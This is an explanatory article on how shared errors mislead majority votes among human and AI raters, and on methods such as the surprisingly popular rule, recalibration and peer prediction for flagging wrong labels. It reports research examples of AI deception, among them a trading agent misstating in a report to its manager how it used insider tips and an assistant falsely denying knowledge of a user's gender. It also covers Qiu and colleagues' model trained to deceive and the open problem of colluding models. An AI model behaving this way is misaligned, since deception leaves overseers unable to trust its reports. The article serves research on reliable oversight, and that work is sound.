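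Knowledge of the subject may help more. A team can use it to judge whether the minority is likely to know something specific that others don't, such as first aid, or to hold a belief that people keep regardless of the evidence. Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the method may work for honest mistakes but not for "tribalism". Prelec accepted in his Scientific American interview that minorities can be far off, but argued that people with more knowledge often realize that others don't share it. For questions that nobody can verify, he proposed tuning the method on questions with known answers and then making a "leap of faith". This approach is reasonable only if both sets of questions attract similar kinds of minorities. Success on state capitals, for example, is weak evidence that the method will work on medical claims that are the subject of conspiracy theories.

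### Experiments with evidence that everyone has seen

Researchers can create a shared error by showing everyone the same unrepresentative evidence. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll showed participants a common set of flips of a biased coin, and some or all participants also saw more flips. Participants then estimated the probability of heads and predicted the others' average estimate. If the common flips included too many heads, everyone's estimate tended to be too high.

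Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, reanalysed the results. He compared the simple average with minimal pivoting and with his own neutral pivoting, which adds the difference between the average estimate and the average prediction twice instead of once. In the model behind these methods, doubling is the largest correction that never has a higher expected error than the simple average in a large crowd. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points:

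| Who saw additional flips | Simple average | Minimal pivoting | Neutral pivoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, each a different set | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Some people, each a different set | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Some people, all the same set | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Predictions substantially reduced the shared error when people had different additional evidence. When the informed participants had all seen the same extra flips, the improvement was only about 8% and not statistically significant. The whole crowd then had only two sets of flips, so if the second set was unrepresentative by chance, it added another shared error that more people could not average out.

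The participants also brought a shared bias of their own. Their estimates and predictions were both too close to 50%, probably, according to Palley and Soll, because some people expect coins to be fair. Minimal pivoting cannot remove a bias that affects both answers equally. If $\bar x$ is the average estimate and $\bar z$ the average prediction without the bias, and the bias shifts both by $d$, the corrected estimate is

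$$(\bar x+d)+\big[(\bar x+d)-(\bar z+d)\big]=\bar x+(\bar x-\bar z)+d$$

The bias cancels out of the difference, so the correction doesn't remove it from the result. This fits Palley and Soll's finding that the correction worked best for coins close to fair and less well for strongly biased ones.

Rilling also calculated which multiple of the difference would have worked best in each of twelve datasets, including estimates of calories and grocery prices, basketball forecasts and trivia. The best multiple was above 1 in all of them and above 5 in half. The predictions therefore tended to show the direction of the error but only part of its size. In the trivia and basketball data, some of the benefit of a larger multiple may come from pushing probabilities towards 0% or 100%, since each answer is either right or wrong.

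These experiments support using people's predictions to counter errors that come from evidence they know they share. They don't test the surprisingly popular rule on votes. The flips were also a visible source of error, unlike a cue that raters fail to notice.

### Why raters miss rare labels together

Raters tend to overlook rare labels. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have observed it in radiology and airport baggage screening. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using images of white blood cells that raters classified as cancerous ("blast") or not. A miss is a blast cell that a rater labels as non-blast, and a false alarm is the opposite error.

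They first reanalysed two laboratory experiments with 39 and 57 students, who knew what share of the images in each block showed blast cells. When these images were rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the images showed blast cells, the average student missed 51.1% of those images.

Epping and colleagues then simulated panels of one, three, five or seven raters per image and took the majority label. Larger panels usually made fewer misses and fewer false alarms. But larger panels missed more blast cells when only 10% of the images showed them, and raised more false alarms when 90% did. Condorcet's theorem predicts this reversal when raters are usually wrong, but the effect on misses should be small, since seven independent raters who each miss 51.1% of blast cells would miss about 52% by majority vote.

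A student who knows that only 10% of the images show blast cells is right to want stronger evidence before reporting one. But every rater applies the same caution, and the majority vote counts it once per rater, as with the art professionals' low price estimates.

Epping and colleagues tested remedies with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the six researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform. Two thirds of the images came from a set of 750 without feedback, of which 20% showed blast cells. The other third had known labels, so participants received feedback on these images and competed for prizes on them. The researchers randomly divided the platform's users into four groups, which differed in whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images showed blast cells, and in whether participants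 gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, individual participants missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the set without feedback and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms, so the two error rates became more similar. At the 20% share, panels of nine missed 28% of blast cells when they voted yes or no, and far fewer when they gave probabilities, which Epping and colleagues averaged.

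The largest improvement came from recalibrating the probabilities. Epping and colleagues used the feedback images to fit the formula

$$\log\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)}=\alpha\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta$$

which turns a stated probability $p$ into a corrected one, $f(p)$. A positive $\beta$ raises every probability, and $\alpha$ makes the probabilities more or less extreme. They first fitted the formula to each participant separately. This backfired with 20% feedback, where individual misses rose to about 60% and panels of nine missed about 55%. The panels' averages were now much too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% actually showed blast cells.

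Applying the formula again, this time to the panels' averages, reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. In the set of 750 images, that is roughly 14 missed blast cells, compared with 42 for yes-or-no panels, and about 18 false alarms, which is more than before. With $\alpha=1$, for example, a $\beta$ of 1.7 would raise an average of 36% to about 75%.

Epping and colleagues suggest that individual recalibration is unstable because each participant saw only a modest number of images with known labels. Another likely reason is that a participant who finds the cells hard to tell apart should seldom state a probability above 50% when only 20% are blast cells. Nine such participants together have more evidence than any one of them, but averaging their probabilities preserves each person's caution, which the second correction removes. Epping and colleagues did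 not test the second correction without individual recalibration, so it is unclear whether the first step was useful.

Errors in the labels also affected the image classifiers that Epping and colleagues trained on those labels. The yes-or-no labels from the groups with 20% feedback missed 28% of blast cells, and a classifier trained on them still missed 24%. The field results come from a single task with two labels, and the feedback images came from the same collection as the rest, so a correction fitted to them may work less well on images from other collections.

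The surprisingly popular rule might help with this kind of shared error, although Epping and colleagues did not collect the vote predictions it needs. Suppose that 10% of images show blast cells, that 49% of raters recognise a typical blast cell, as in the laboratory experiment, and that 5% mistake any other cell for a blast cell (an invented figure). Ideal raters looking at a blast cell would predict 17% "blast" votes on average. The actual vote of 49% would be higher than predicted, so the rule would select the correct label. The raters would not have to know how many blast cells their colleagues miss. If they wrongly believed that 80% of raters recognise a blast cell, their average prediction would be 29%, still well below the actual vote.

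## What carries over to raters of AI outputs

AI developers use labels both to train models and to test them. In training, raters often compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score, so that the scores match the raters' choices. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply A, with score $r_A$, to reply B, with score $r_B$, is

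$$P(\text{A preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The developer then trains the main model to produce replies with high scores.

Random errors do limited damage here. If every rater can tell which reply is better but one vote in ten is a slip, the better reply still scores higher, by $\log 9\approx2.2$. A shared error can reverse the order. Suppose a wrong answer to a medical question has a long list of references, and 70% of raters prefer it to the correct answer. The wrong answer then scores higher by $\log\frac{7}{3}\approx0.85$, and more votes only make this figure more precise. If raters make the same mistake on many prompts, the reward model learns to favour reference lists. The main model then learns to add them to its answers, even on prompts that no rater has seen.

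The same error can also hide the damage when the developer tests the model. If the raters' mistake makes ten answers wrong in the answer key of a 100-item test, a model that answers every item correctly scores 90%, while one that has learned the mistake but is otherwise correct scores 100%.

### Facts, rules and values

Raters may disagree about a borderline output because they differ over a fact, over what a rule means, or over values. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as separate weaknesses of human supervision. Only disagreements about facts clearly have a correct answer that a method for finding wrong labels could recover.

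For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on eight datasets that include examples of all three. One factual question asks for a Danish film director born exactly 60 years after a Danish film producer and 24 years after a Danish singer, so birth dates determine the answer regardless of how people vote. Of three raters working without AI help, one correctly named Nicolas Winding Refn, and the other two named two different directors.

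In another dataset, the task is to judge whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive. In one item, an AI trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips, then mentions the tips in a report to its manager but claims that it has "not acted directly" on them. The answer key labels the report not deceptive because it discloses the tips' role. Three raters working alone chose the same label, but both AI models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, called the report deceptive. The models may have overlooked the disclosure, or they may have counted a half-truth as deception, which is a reasonable reading of the word. Sonnet labeled 31 insider-trading reports deceptive that the human committees correctly judged not deceptive, while the committees wrongly labeled only two deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet's pattern could be a systematic error or a consistent reading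 of an unclear rule.

The majority is wrong about such an item if it applies the rule differently from how the rule's author decided the case. If the author never considered partial disclosure, there is no correct label yet. Vote predictions are of little help when both sides find their own reading obvious. If a share $V$ of raters reads the rule one way, and each side expects a share $p$ of the others to agree with it, the prediction gap is

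$$V-\big[Vp+(1-V)(1-p)\big]=(1-p)(2V-1)$$

This is positive whenever $V$ is above one half, so the surprisingly popular rule just returns the majority label.

Shi and colleagues' example for values is a dataset of questions about which of two chatbot replies is better. The answer counted as correct is the one preferred by the person who had the original conversation. Committees of three matched that person on 46% of the test items, no better than a coin toss. They had not seen the earlier conversation, and even if they had, their tastes might have differed from that person's. On questions like these, a majority can be wrong about what someone else prefers, or unrepresentative of a larger group, but not wrong about its own preferences.

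The surprisingly popular rule can therefore mislead when applied to questions of value. In an invented example, 70 of 100 raters belong to group A, in which 20% find a joke offensive, and 30 belong to group B, in which 80% do. Overall, 38% vote "offensive". If group A predicts that 20% of raters will vote this way and group B predicts 40%, the average prediction is 26%. The actual share is higher, so "offensive" is surprisingly popular, but this shows only that group A underestimated how many raters would object.

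A better question is "What share of group B would find this offensive?" because it specifies the group. If group A's members predict 30% and the actual share is 80%, they are poor judges of how group B will react. Their prediction can be checked against the actual share even if there is no correct answer to whether the joke is offensive.

### Open questions about human supervision

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists confidence weighting and the pooling of raters as open problems. One question is whether developers could improve training by giving less weight to choices that a rater is unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated. The agenda assumes that an output's quality is knowable in principle, even if raters can't see it immediately, so it applies better to factual errors than to differences in values. Its list of problems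 does not include asking raters to predict one another's votes.

Koriat's general-knowledge results suggest that weighting answers by stated confidence would do little to correct errors that most people share. At the confidence levels he measured, popular wrong answers would get only about 12% less weight than popular right ones, and still more weight than the minority's correct answers to the same questions.

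AISI also asks how to help human auditors find rare failures in a stream of AI actions that are nearly all harmless. Epping and colleagues studied the same problem with rare cancer cells.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper about AI systems that do safety research, explain why some of these errors may be hard to remove. They argue that human judgement is "systematically flawed" on some research tasks that have no clear criteria for success, such as judging what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. People can do other tasks without precise criteria reliably, such as recognising a bus in a picture.

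Bowkis and colleagues use the historical example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled through. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Scientists usually correct their errors by repeated testing, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the correction may come too late for AI safety, because a developer could release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

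Training on human approval can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, which is 55% overall. If training removes everything they catch, 10 obvious and 80 subtle mistakes remain. At the same rates, reviewers would catch only 28% of these. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are still fairly easy to catch, so this is more a warning about later systems.

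To study the problem, they suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, with the experts' answers as ground truth. Researchers could use the same design to test whether non-experts' predictions of each other's votes reveal when their majority is wrong.

### Committees of three on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues provide direct evidence on how often small panels err when judging AI outputs and doing related safety tasks. They recruited 416 raters through the online research platform Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Each item received three ratings without AI help and three with each of two kinds of AI help. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction.

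Without help, the committees' most common answer was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. A team should expect higher figures in ordinary labelling, because Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They also accepted answer keys that were at least 90% accurate, so some apparent errors may be errors in the key.

| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
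|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committee and Sonnet are both wrong on 22% of items, compared with about 13% if their errors were unrelated. Always choosing correctly between their two answers would still raise accuracy to 78.0%, so the practical problem is knowing when to trust the committee.

The committee's level of agreement only weakly indicates whether a label is correct. Its discrimination score was 0.64, where chance would give 0.50. That is, a randomly chosen correct label had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The models' stated confidence separated their own right and wrong answers somewhat better, scoring 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

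A score of 0.64 would result if, for example, committees were unanimous on 60% of the labels they got right and 32% of those they got wrong. Out of 1,000 items with 375 wrong labels, 505 would then have split votes. Rechecking all of these would find 255 of the wrong labels. The other 120 would be among the 495 unanimous labels, so about 24% of the unanimous labels would be wrong.

Shi and colleagues then tested rules for choosing between the human and AI answers across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. One of the simplest rules compares how consistently the three raters answered with how consistently the model answered in five attempts. It raised accuracy across the test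 items from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. Perfect choices between the human and AI answers would have reached 79.1%.

Shared errors explain some of the failures. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the rule replaced a correct answer from Sonnet with a wrong human answer six times. In five of those cases, two raters had agreed on "unknown, unknown, unknown", presumably because people who can't solve a puzzle tend to give the same default answer. With household robots, the model was the one that repeated an error. On 39 unsafe tasks that the committee got right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, and the rule kept it each time because it gives ties to the model.

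Shi and colleagues rescaled the models' confidence to calibrate it better, but this did not solve the problem. Confidence then differed from accuracy by an average of 4 to 9 points when all the datasets were pooled, but by 14 to 18 points within individual datasets. A team working on one kind of task would face the larger errors.

The raters also reported their confidence, on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". Shi and colleagues use these ratings in some of their comparisons but give no figure for how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In one example, three people correctly recognised a deceptive reply with 0%, 75% and 50% confidence, so a cut-off at 60% would have discarded two correct answers. Shi and colleagues did not ask raters to predict how others would vote, so the study can't show whether such predictions would have exposed the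 committees' wrong labels.

### When raters see an AI model's suggestions

One kind of help in the study showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the committees became much less likely to be right when the model was wrong:

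| Committee accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's suggestions, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's suggestions, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On items the models got right, the committees improved by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini. The raters therefore moved towards the models' answers, whether right or wrong. For Sonnet, the share of all items on which the committee could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

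In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked without help recognised the second message as deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included both the correct reading and an argument that the message was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw them answered wrongly.

Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of ratings in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so part of the difference could come from the raters themselves. The comparison also depends on equal panel sizes. At one stage, the unassisted panels on one dataset included older ratings, which gave them about seven responses per question, while the other panels had about three. The extra votes made unassisted raters look better, so the researchers removed the older ratings.

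When every rater sees the same suggestion, it is shared evidence. Raters' predictions of each other's votes might correct for its influence, but only if raters realise how persuasive it is to others. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether it helps to collect people's judgements before showing them advice.

### AI models as raters

Developers also use AI models to judge outputs, and the cheapest panel is one model that answers the same question several times. The answers are independent draws, but each has the same chance of being wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the probability that voting selects the right one falls to zero as the number of draws grows, which is the reverse case of Condorcet's theorem.

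Using different models helps less than it might seem. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and a human committee's. If every pair in a panel of $n$ judges has an error correlation of $\varphi$, the average of their votes is only as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. At 0.60, ten judges are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 1.7. Some of the correlation arises because certain items are difficult for everyone. But people and models faced the same items, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the two models' errors were more alike.

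Common training data is a likely reason. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared data, training methods and, for copies of one model, shared parameters may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. Models that have read the same text may learn the same misleading associations, much as people associate Pennsylvania with Philadelphia. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions. In one of six test settings, they chose popular but wrong options 66% of the time. When they erred in that setting on questions whose answers they knew, they chose an option more popular than the correct one 99.8% of the time. Correcting for popularity improved all 22 models, so at least some of these errors did not come from missing knowledge.

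When the majority of AI answers to a question is wrong, there may also be no correct answer among the minority. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, asked three openly available models 150 questions from mathematics competitions and collected 16 answers per question from each. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases. No rule that selects among the existing answers, including the surprisingly popular rule, could have corrected the other 57%.

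Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers per question and replaced the majority's answer if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. For every 100 answers, this corrected 2.8 wrong ones and replaced 0.7 right ones with wrong ones. When at least six of the eight had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 and made no right answers wrong. Running a program can reveal a mistake that the model would repeat if it reasoned again, but a program can also solve the wrong problem.

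Ma and Zhang also took the eight extra answers from a different model. When that model was more accurate, the extra answers corrected more errors than they introduced, but there was no clear evidence that combining the two models beat using the more accurate one alone. The earlier results for doctors of unequal ability were similar.

### Vote predictions for machines

Unlike a language model, a simple classifier can't answer a question about how others will vote, because it is a program that only assigns labels. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) trained 15 classifiers on each of 12 datasets. To supply the missing predictions, they trained additional programs for each classifier to predict from an item's features what share of the other classifiers would agree with that classifier. They then applied the surprisingly popular rule to the actual votes and these predicted shares.

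Luo and Liu report the gains over majority voting mainly for items with close votes. Their method got 48 more of the 149 close-vote spam emails right than majority voting did, and 8 more of the 51 close-vote breast cancer cases. They also compared it with standard ways of combining classifiers on three datasets. Its accuracy on breast cancer was 96.1%, against 95.1% for the three standard methods, a difference of three cases out of about 284. It scored 77.2% on a German dataset, against 75.6% for the best standard method.

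A second version learns when to reject the majority's answer by training directly on items with known labels. It corrected 70 of 76 close votes on spam emails but scored only 94.0% on breast cancer, below the standard methods. It needs ground truth for every training item and does not use vote predictions.

The version with predictions has a conceptual weakness. A trained classifier always gives the same label to the same features, so the features determine the vote. A perfect prediction would equal the actual vote, so the prediction gap would always be zero. The method can therefore work only because its predictions are imperfect. It probably compares the vote on an item with the votes on similar items, but the theory requires predictions that reflect how raters would have voted if the other answer had been true.

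A language model that could predict its own panel perfectly would have the same problem. Ai and colleagues raise a further doubt by proving that the rule can lose its advantage among AI models.

Luo and Liu's experiments also provide little evidence about shared errors. To make the classifiers differ, they flipped 6%, 8% or 10% of the training labels at random. They did not test labels that were wrong in a consistent direction, such as those from raters who are all misled by the same cue.

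### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score language models without an answer key. Their method is a form of peer prediction, the family of payment rules that includes the Bayesian truth serum. One model's answer, $A_s$, receives a score for how much it helps another model, called the expert, to predict a third model's answer, $A_t$:

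$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

The score is positive if the expert finds $A_t$ more likely after seeing $A_s$. The idea is that an informed answer helps predict both correct answers and other people's mistakes. If everyone shares a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no participant can expect a higher score in any other equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately optimal when priors differ, provided the groups of models and experts are large and their priors come from the same population.

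The models of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions show how this score treats a wrong majority. For Philadelphia, an expert who knows the model expects 5/6 of the votes to be "yes". A yes answer raises this to 6/7, and a no answer lowers it to 5/7. Averaged over the actual votes, two thirds of which are "yes", a no answer scores

$$\tfrac23\log\frac{5/7}{5/6}+\tfrac13\log\frac{2/7}{1/6}\approx0.08$$

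The same calculation gives these results for the other answers, and for the earlier leaflet whose professional layout misled most raters:

| Item | Score of the majority's answer | Score of the minority's answer | Higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | −0.03 | +0.08 | right |
| Columbia | +0.17 | −0.15 | right |
| Leaflet with the professional layout | +0.03 | −0.07 | wrong |

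The score favours the same answers as the surprisingly popular rule, so it also rewards a shared mistake that the expert does not expect.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. The scores also detected deception better as the models became larger relative to the expert. By contrast, a model that judged the answers itself did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

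These results concern deliberate deception. In the training experiment, four copies of the same model answered each question, and only one had instructions to deceive. The three honest copies could outvote it, but a shared error would affect them too. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover a single participant who deviates from honesty, and that collusion remains an open problem. Models with the same training could give matching wrong answers without colluding.

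## How a labelling team can use the signals

A team that wants to try these signals can work through seven steps:

1. Each rater labels the item alone, before seeing other raters' votes or an AI model's suggestion.
2. Each rater states their confidence in that label.
3. Each rater predicts what share of the other raters will choose each label.
4. The team computes the prediction gap for the majority label.
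5. The team flags the item if this gap is clearly negative. It can also flag items on which the minority is much more confident than the majority.
6. Adjudicators, who have more time or expertise than the raters, settle the flagged items.
7. The team runs the same steps on items with known answers, to measure how often flags are right and how many wrong labels they miss.

Suppose that a user with a cold asks a chatbot for advice, and it recommends the maximum daily dose of paracetamol tablets plus a hot lemon cold remedy. The guideline forbids advice that exceeds a medicine's daily limit. Of 15 experts, nine call the reply acceptable and predict on average that 85% of the others will agree. The other six call it a violation and predict 70% "acceptable" votes. Both groups are equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence still returns "acceptable". The average prediction is

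$$\frac{9\cdot85\%+6\cdot70\%}{15}=79\%$$

"Acceptable" actually received 60% of the votes, so the gap is −19 points and "violation" is surprisingly popular. With these predictions, "acceptable" would have needed at least 13 of the 15 votes to exceed its predicted share.

The six may have realised that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and expected most colleagues to overlook this. But the same answers could appear if the six had misread the guideline and the nine had overestimated their own support. The team should therefore flag the item but not change its label yet.

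### Sampling error in small panels

Chance could also explain part of the gap, because another 15 experts would vote slightly differently. The typical sampling error of a vote share $V$ among $n$ raters is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\cdot0.4}{15}}\approx13\text{ points}$$

A gap of 19 points is about 1.5 times this error. Researchers usually want a gap of at least twice the error before they rule out chance, so the gap on this one item is only suggestive. The table shows the same gap for panels of other sizes. Its last column assumes that 79% of all such experts would accept the reply, as the panel predicted.

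| Raters | "Acceptable" votes | Sampling error of the vote share | Chance of so few "acceptable" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 22 points | 28% |
| 15 | 9 | 13 points | 7% |
| 30 | 18 | 9 points | 1% |

With five raters, the gap is smaller than the sampling error. If one of the two dissenters had voted "acceptable" and made the same prediction as the other raters who voted that way, the vote share would have been 80%, the average prediction 82% and the gap only −2 points. Small panels also have too few votes to check precise predictions. Lehmann points out that it takes at least 16 responses to check a prediction that 1 in 16 reviewers will recommend a paper.

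In a small panel, a rater's own vote is a large part of the tally, so the team should compare each rater's prediction with the votes of the others. In the panel of five, three raters voted "acceptable" and two voted "violation". The share of peers who voted "acceptable" is therefore 50% (two of four) for a rater who voted "acceptable" and 75% (three of four) for one who voted "violation".

| Rater's vote | Prediction | Share in the whole panel | Share among the other four |
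|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | 85% | 60% | 50% |
| "Violation" | 70% | 60% | 75% |

The dissenters overestimate the "acceptable" vote by 10 points when their predictions are compared with the whole panel's votes. If each rater's own vote is left out, the dissenters underestimate it by 5 points and the majority overestimates it by 35. The average gap is −19 points either way, so leaving out the rater's own vote matters only when the team judges or pays individual predictors.

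*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* proves that raters should shift their predictions toward their own vote if the team scores them only on how well they predict a tally that includes it. Someone who votes "violation" and expects 70% of four peers to disagree would do best to report 56%, the expected share of all five votes. Witkowski and Parkes avoid this problem by scoring each prediction against another rater's vote.

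A team with five raters per item can still use the gap to decide which items should get more votes. Adding ten experts to a flagged item would bring its panel to 15. The team should also look at the new votes separately, because it chose the item for its extreme first result, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated.

### Why flags should lead to review

Even a useful flag can be wrong most of the time, because most majority labels are correct. Suppose that 5% of majority labels are wrong, and that a flag catches 60% of the wrong ones but also marks 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 items, the result is:

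| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Majority label correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flags are right, or 24%. If the team reversed every flagged label, it would correct 30 labels and make 95 correct ones wrong. Together with the 20 unflagged errors, that makes 115 wrong labels, so the error rate would rise from 5% to 11.5%. If perfect adjudicators instead reviewed the flagged items, which are 12.5% of the total, only the 20 unflagged errors would remain, and the error rate would fall to 2%.

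In general, if a share $e$ of majority labels is wrong, and the flag marks a share $s$ of the wrong labels and a share $f$ of the correct ones, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{es}{es+(1-e)f}$$

With two possible labels, automatically reversing flagged majority labels helps only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. If the flag catches $s=60\%$ of wrong majority labels and mistakenly flags $f=10\%$ of correct ones, reversal helps only when more than one in seven majority labels are wrong. With three or more possible labels, reversal is riskier because the team must also choose the right replacement.

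Results from a different kind of flag give a rough idea of how many labels a team might need to review and how many of those would be wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) reports using four language models to recheck the labels in four datasets that ask whether one text is consistent with another. The models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Experts who reviewed these disagreements sided with the models in roughly 28% to 62% of cases. Where the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong.

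Reversing labels should help at that level, and it did when Nahum and colleagues trained classifiers on the corrected data. Reversing the labels that the models most confidently rejected gave better classifiers than deleting those items, but reversing randomly chosen labels did more harm than deleting them. The experts did not check the labels that the models agreed with, so the study does not show how many errors the models missed.

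### What adjudicators do

Adjudicators should judge a flagged item before they see the majority label. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, two experts labelled the disputed items independently, in shuffled order and without seeing the original labels or the models' labels. They agreed on 76% of the items at first and on 93% after discussing their differences.

Raters will still disagree on some items, so the team needs a rule for ending the discussion. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) describes one used for images of diabetic eye disease. Two retina specialists took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded the image three times, a senior specialist decided the grade independently.

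Even among specialists, discussion can correct errors that a majority vote misses. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to grade images for the same disease and then discuss every image on which they differed. Before the discussion, their majority vote missed 11.9% of the cases they eventually judged at least moderate, and the individual specialists missed between 18% and 26%. They did not re-examine images on which they had all agreed, so any error all three shared would have remained.

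A labelling team can look for wrong labels that the signals missed by sending adjudicators a random sample of unflagged items. Including these items also keeps adjudicators from assuming that every item they see has a wrong label. In the example with 1,000 items, 2.3% of the unflagged labels are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain four or five errors on average.

The adjudicators must also be more reliable than the majority vote on the flagged items. The majority label is right on 95 of these 125 items, so adjudicators who are right on less than 76% of them would add errors. Adjudicators who are right on 90% would leave about 12 errors among the flagged items, making the overall error rate about 3.3%, compared with 2% if they made no mistakes.

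They should record why a label was wrong as well as correcting it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of bad labels, which need different remedies. The examples here are invented:

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rater did not follow the instructions | The rater read only half of the chatbot's reply | Give feedback or retrain the rater |
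| The instructions leave the answer open | The guideline doesn't say whether to add up doses from two products | Clarify the guideline |
| The item lacks information | The reply doesn't say what the cold remedy contains | Add the information or drop the item |
| The answer depends on personal values | Raters disagree about whether the reply is too blunt | Revise the question or the labels |
| The wrong kind of rater answered | An AI model rated a reply for a study of human preferences | Choose other raters |

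Discussions in Krause and colleagues' study revealed a problem with the instructions. Some specialists had been counting deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the protocol specified. Agreeing on the definition fixed this, which more votes from the same specialists would not have done.

Asking a rater to label an item again some weeks later can help separate careless slips from stable opinions. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported such a check.

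### Comparing the cost with other methods

Suppose one adjudication costs as much as ten ordinary votes. Reviewing the 125 flagged items then costs as much as 1,250 votes and corrects 30 labels, or about 42 votes per correction. Reviewing items at random would cost 200 votes per correction, because only one item in 20 has a wrong label.

But if the extra questions double the time each rating takes, asking five raters to answer them for all 1,000 items takes as much time as another 5,000 votes. This brings the total to 6,250 votes, or 208 per correction, which is slightly worse than random review.

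The team can avoid most of this extra work by asking for predictions only when the first votes are split, since the gap can't be evidence against a unanimous label. If 30% of the items have split votes, the extra questions add the equivalent of 1,500 votes, or about 92 per correction. The team should also ask for predictions on some unanimous items, so that raters can't infer a split from being asked.

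**Adding raters.** Using the 1,250 votes for extra raters instead of adjudication would add slightly more than one rater per item, which would help only with random errors. But when the task is quick, an extra vote could easily take less time than a prediction of how others will vote. In the main dataset that *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses, raters took an average of 0.9 seconds to answer a question about a person in a street scene.

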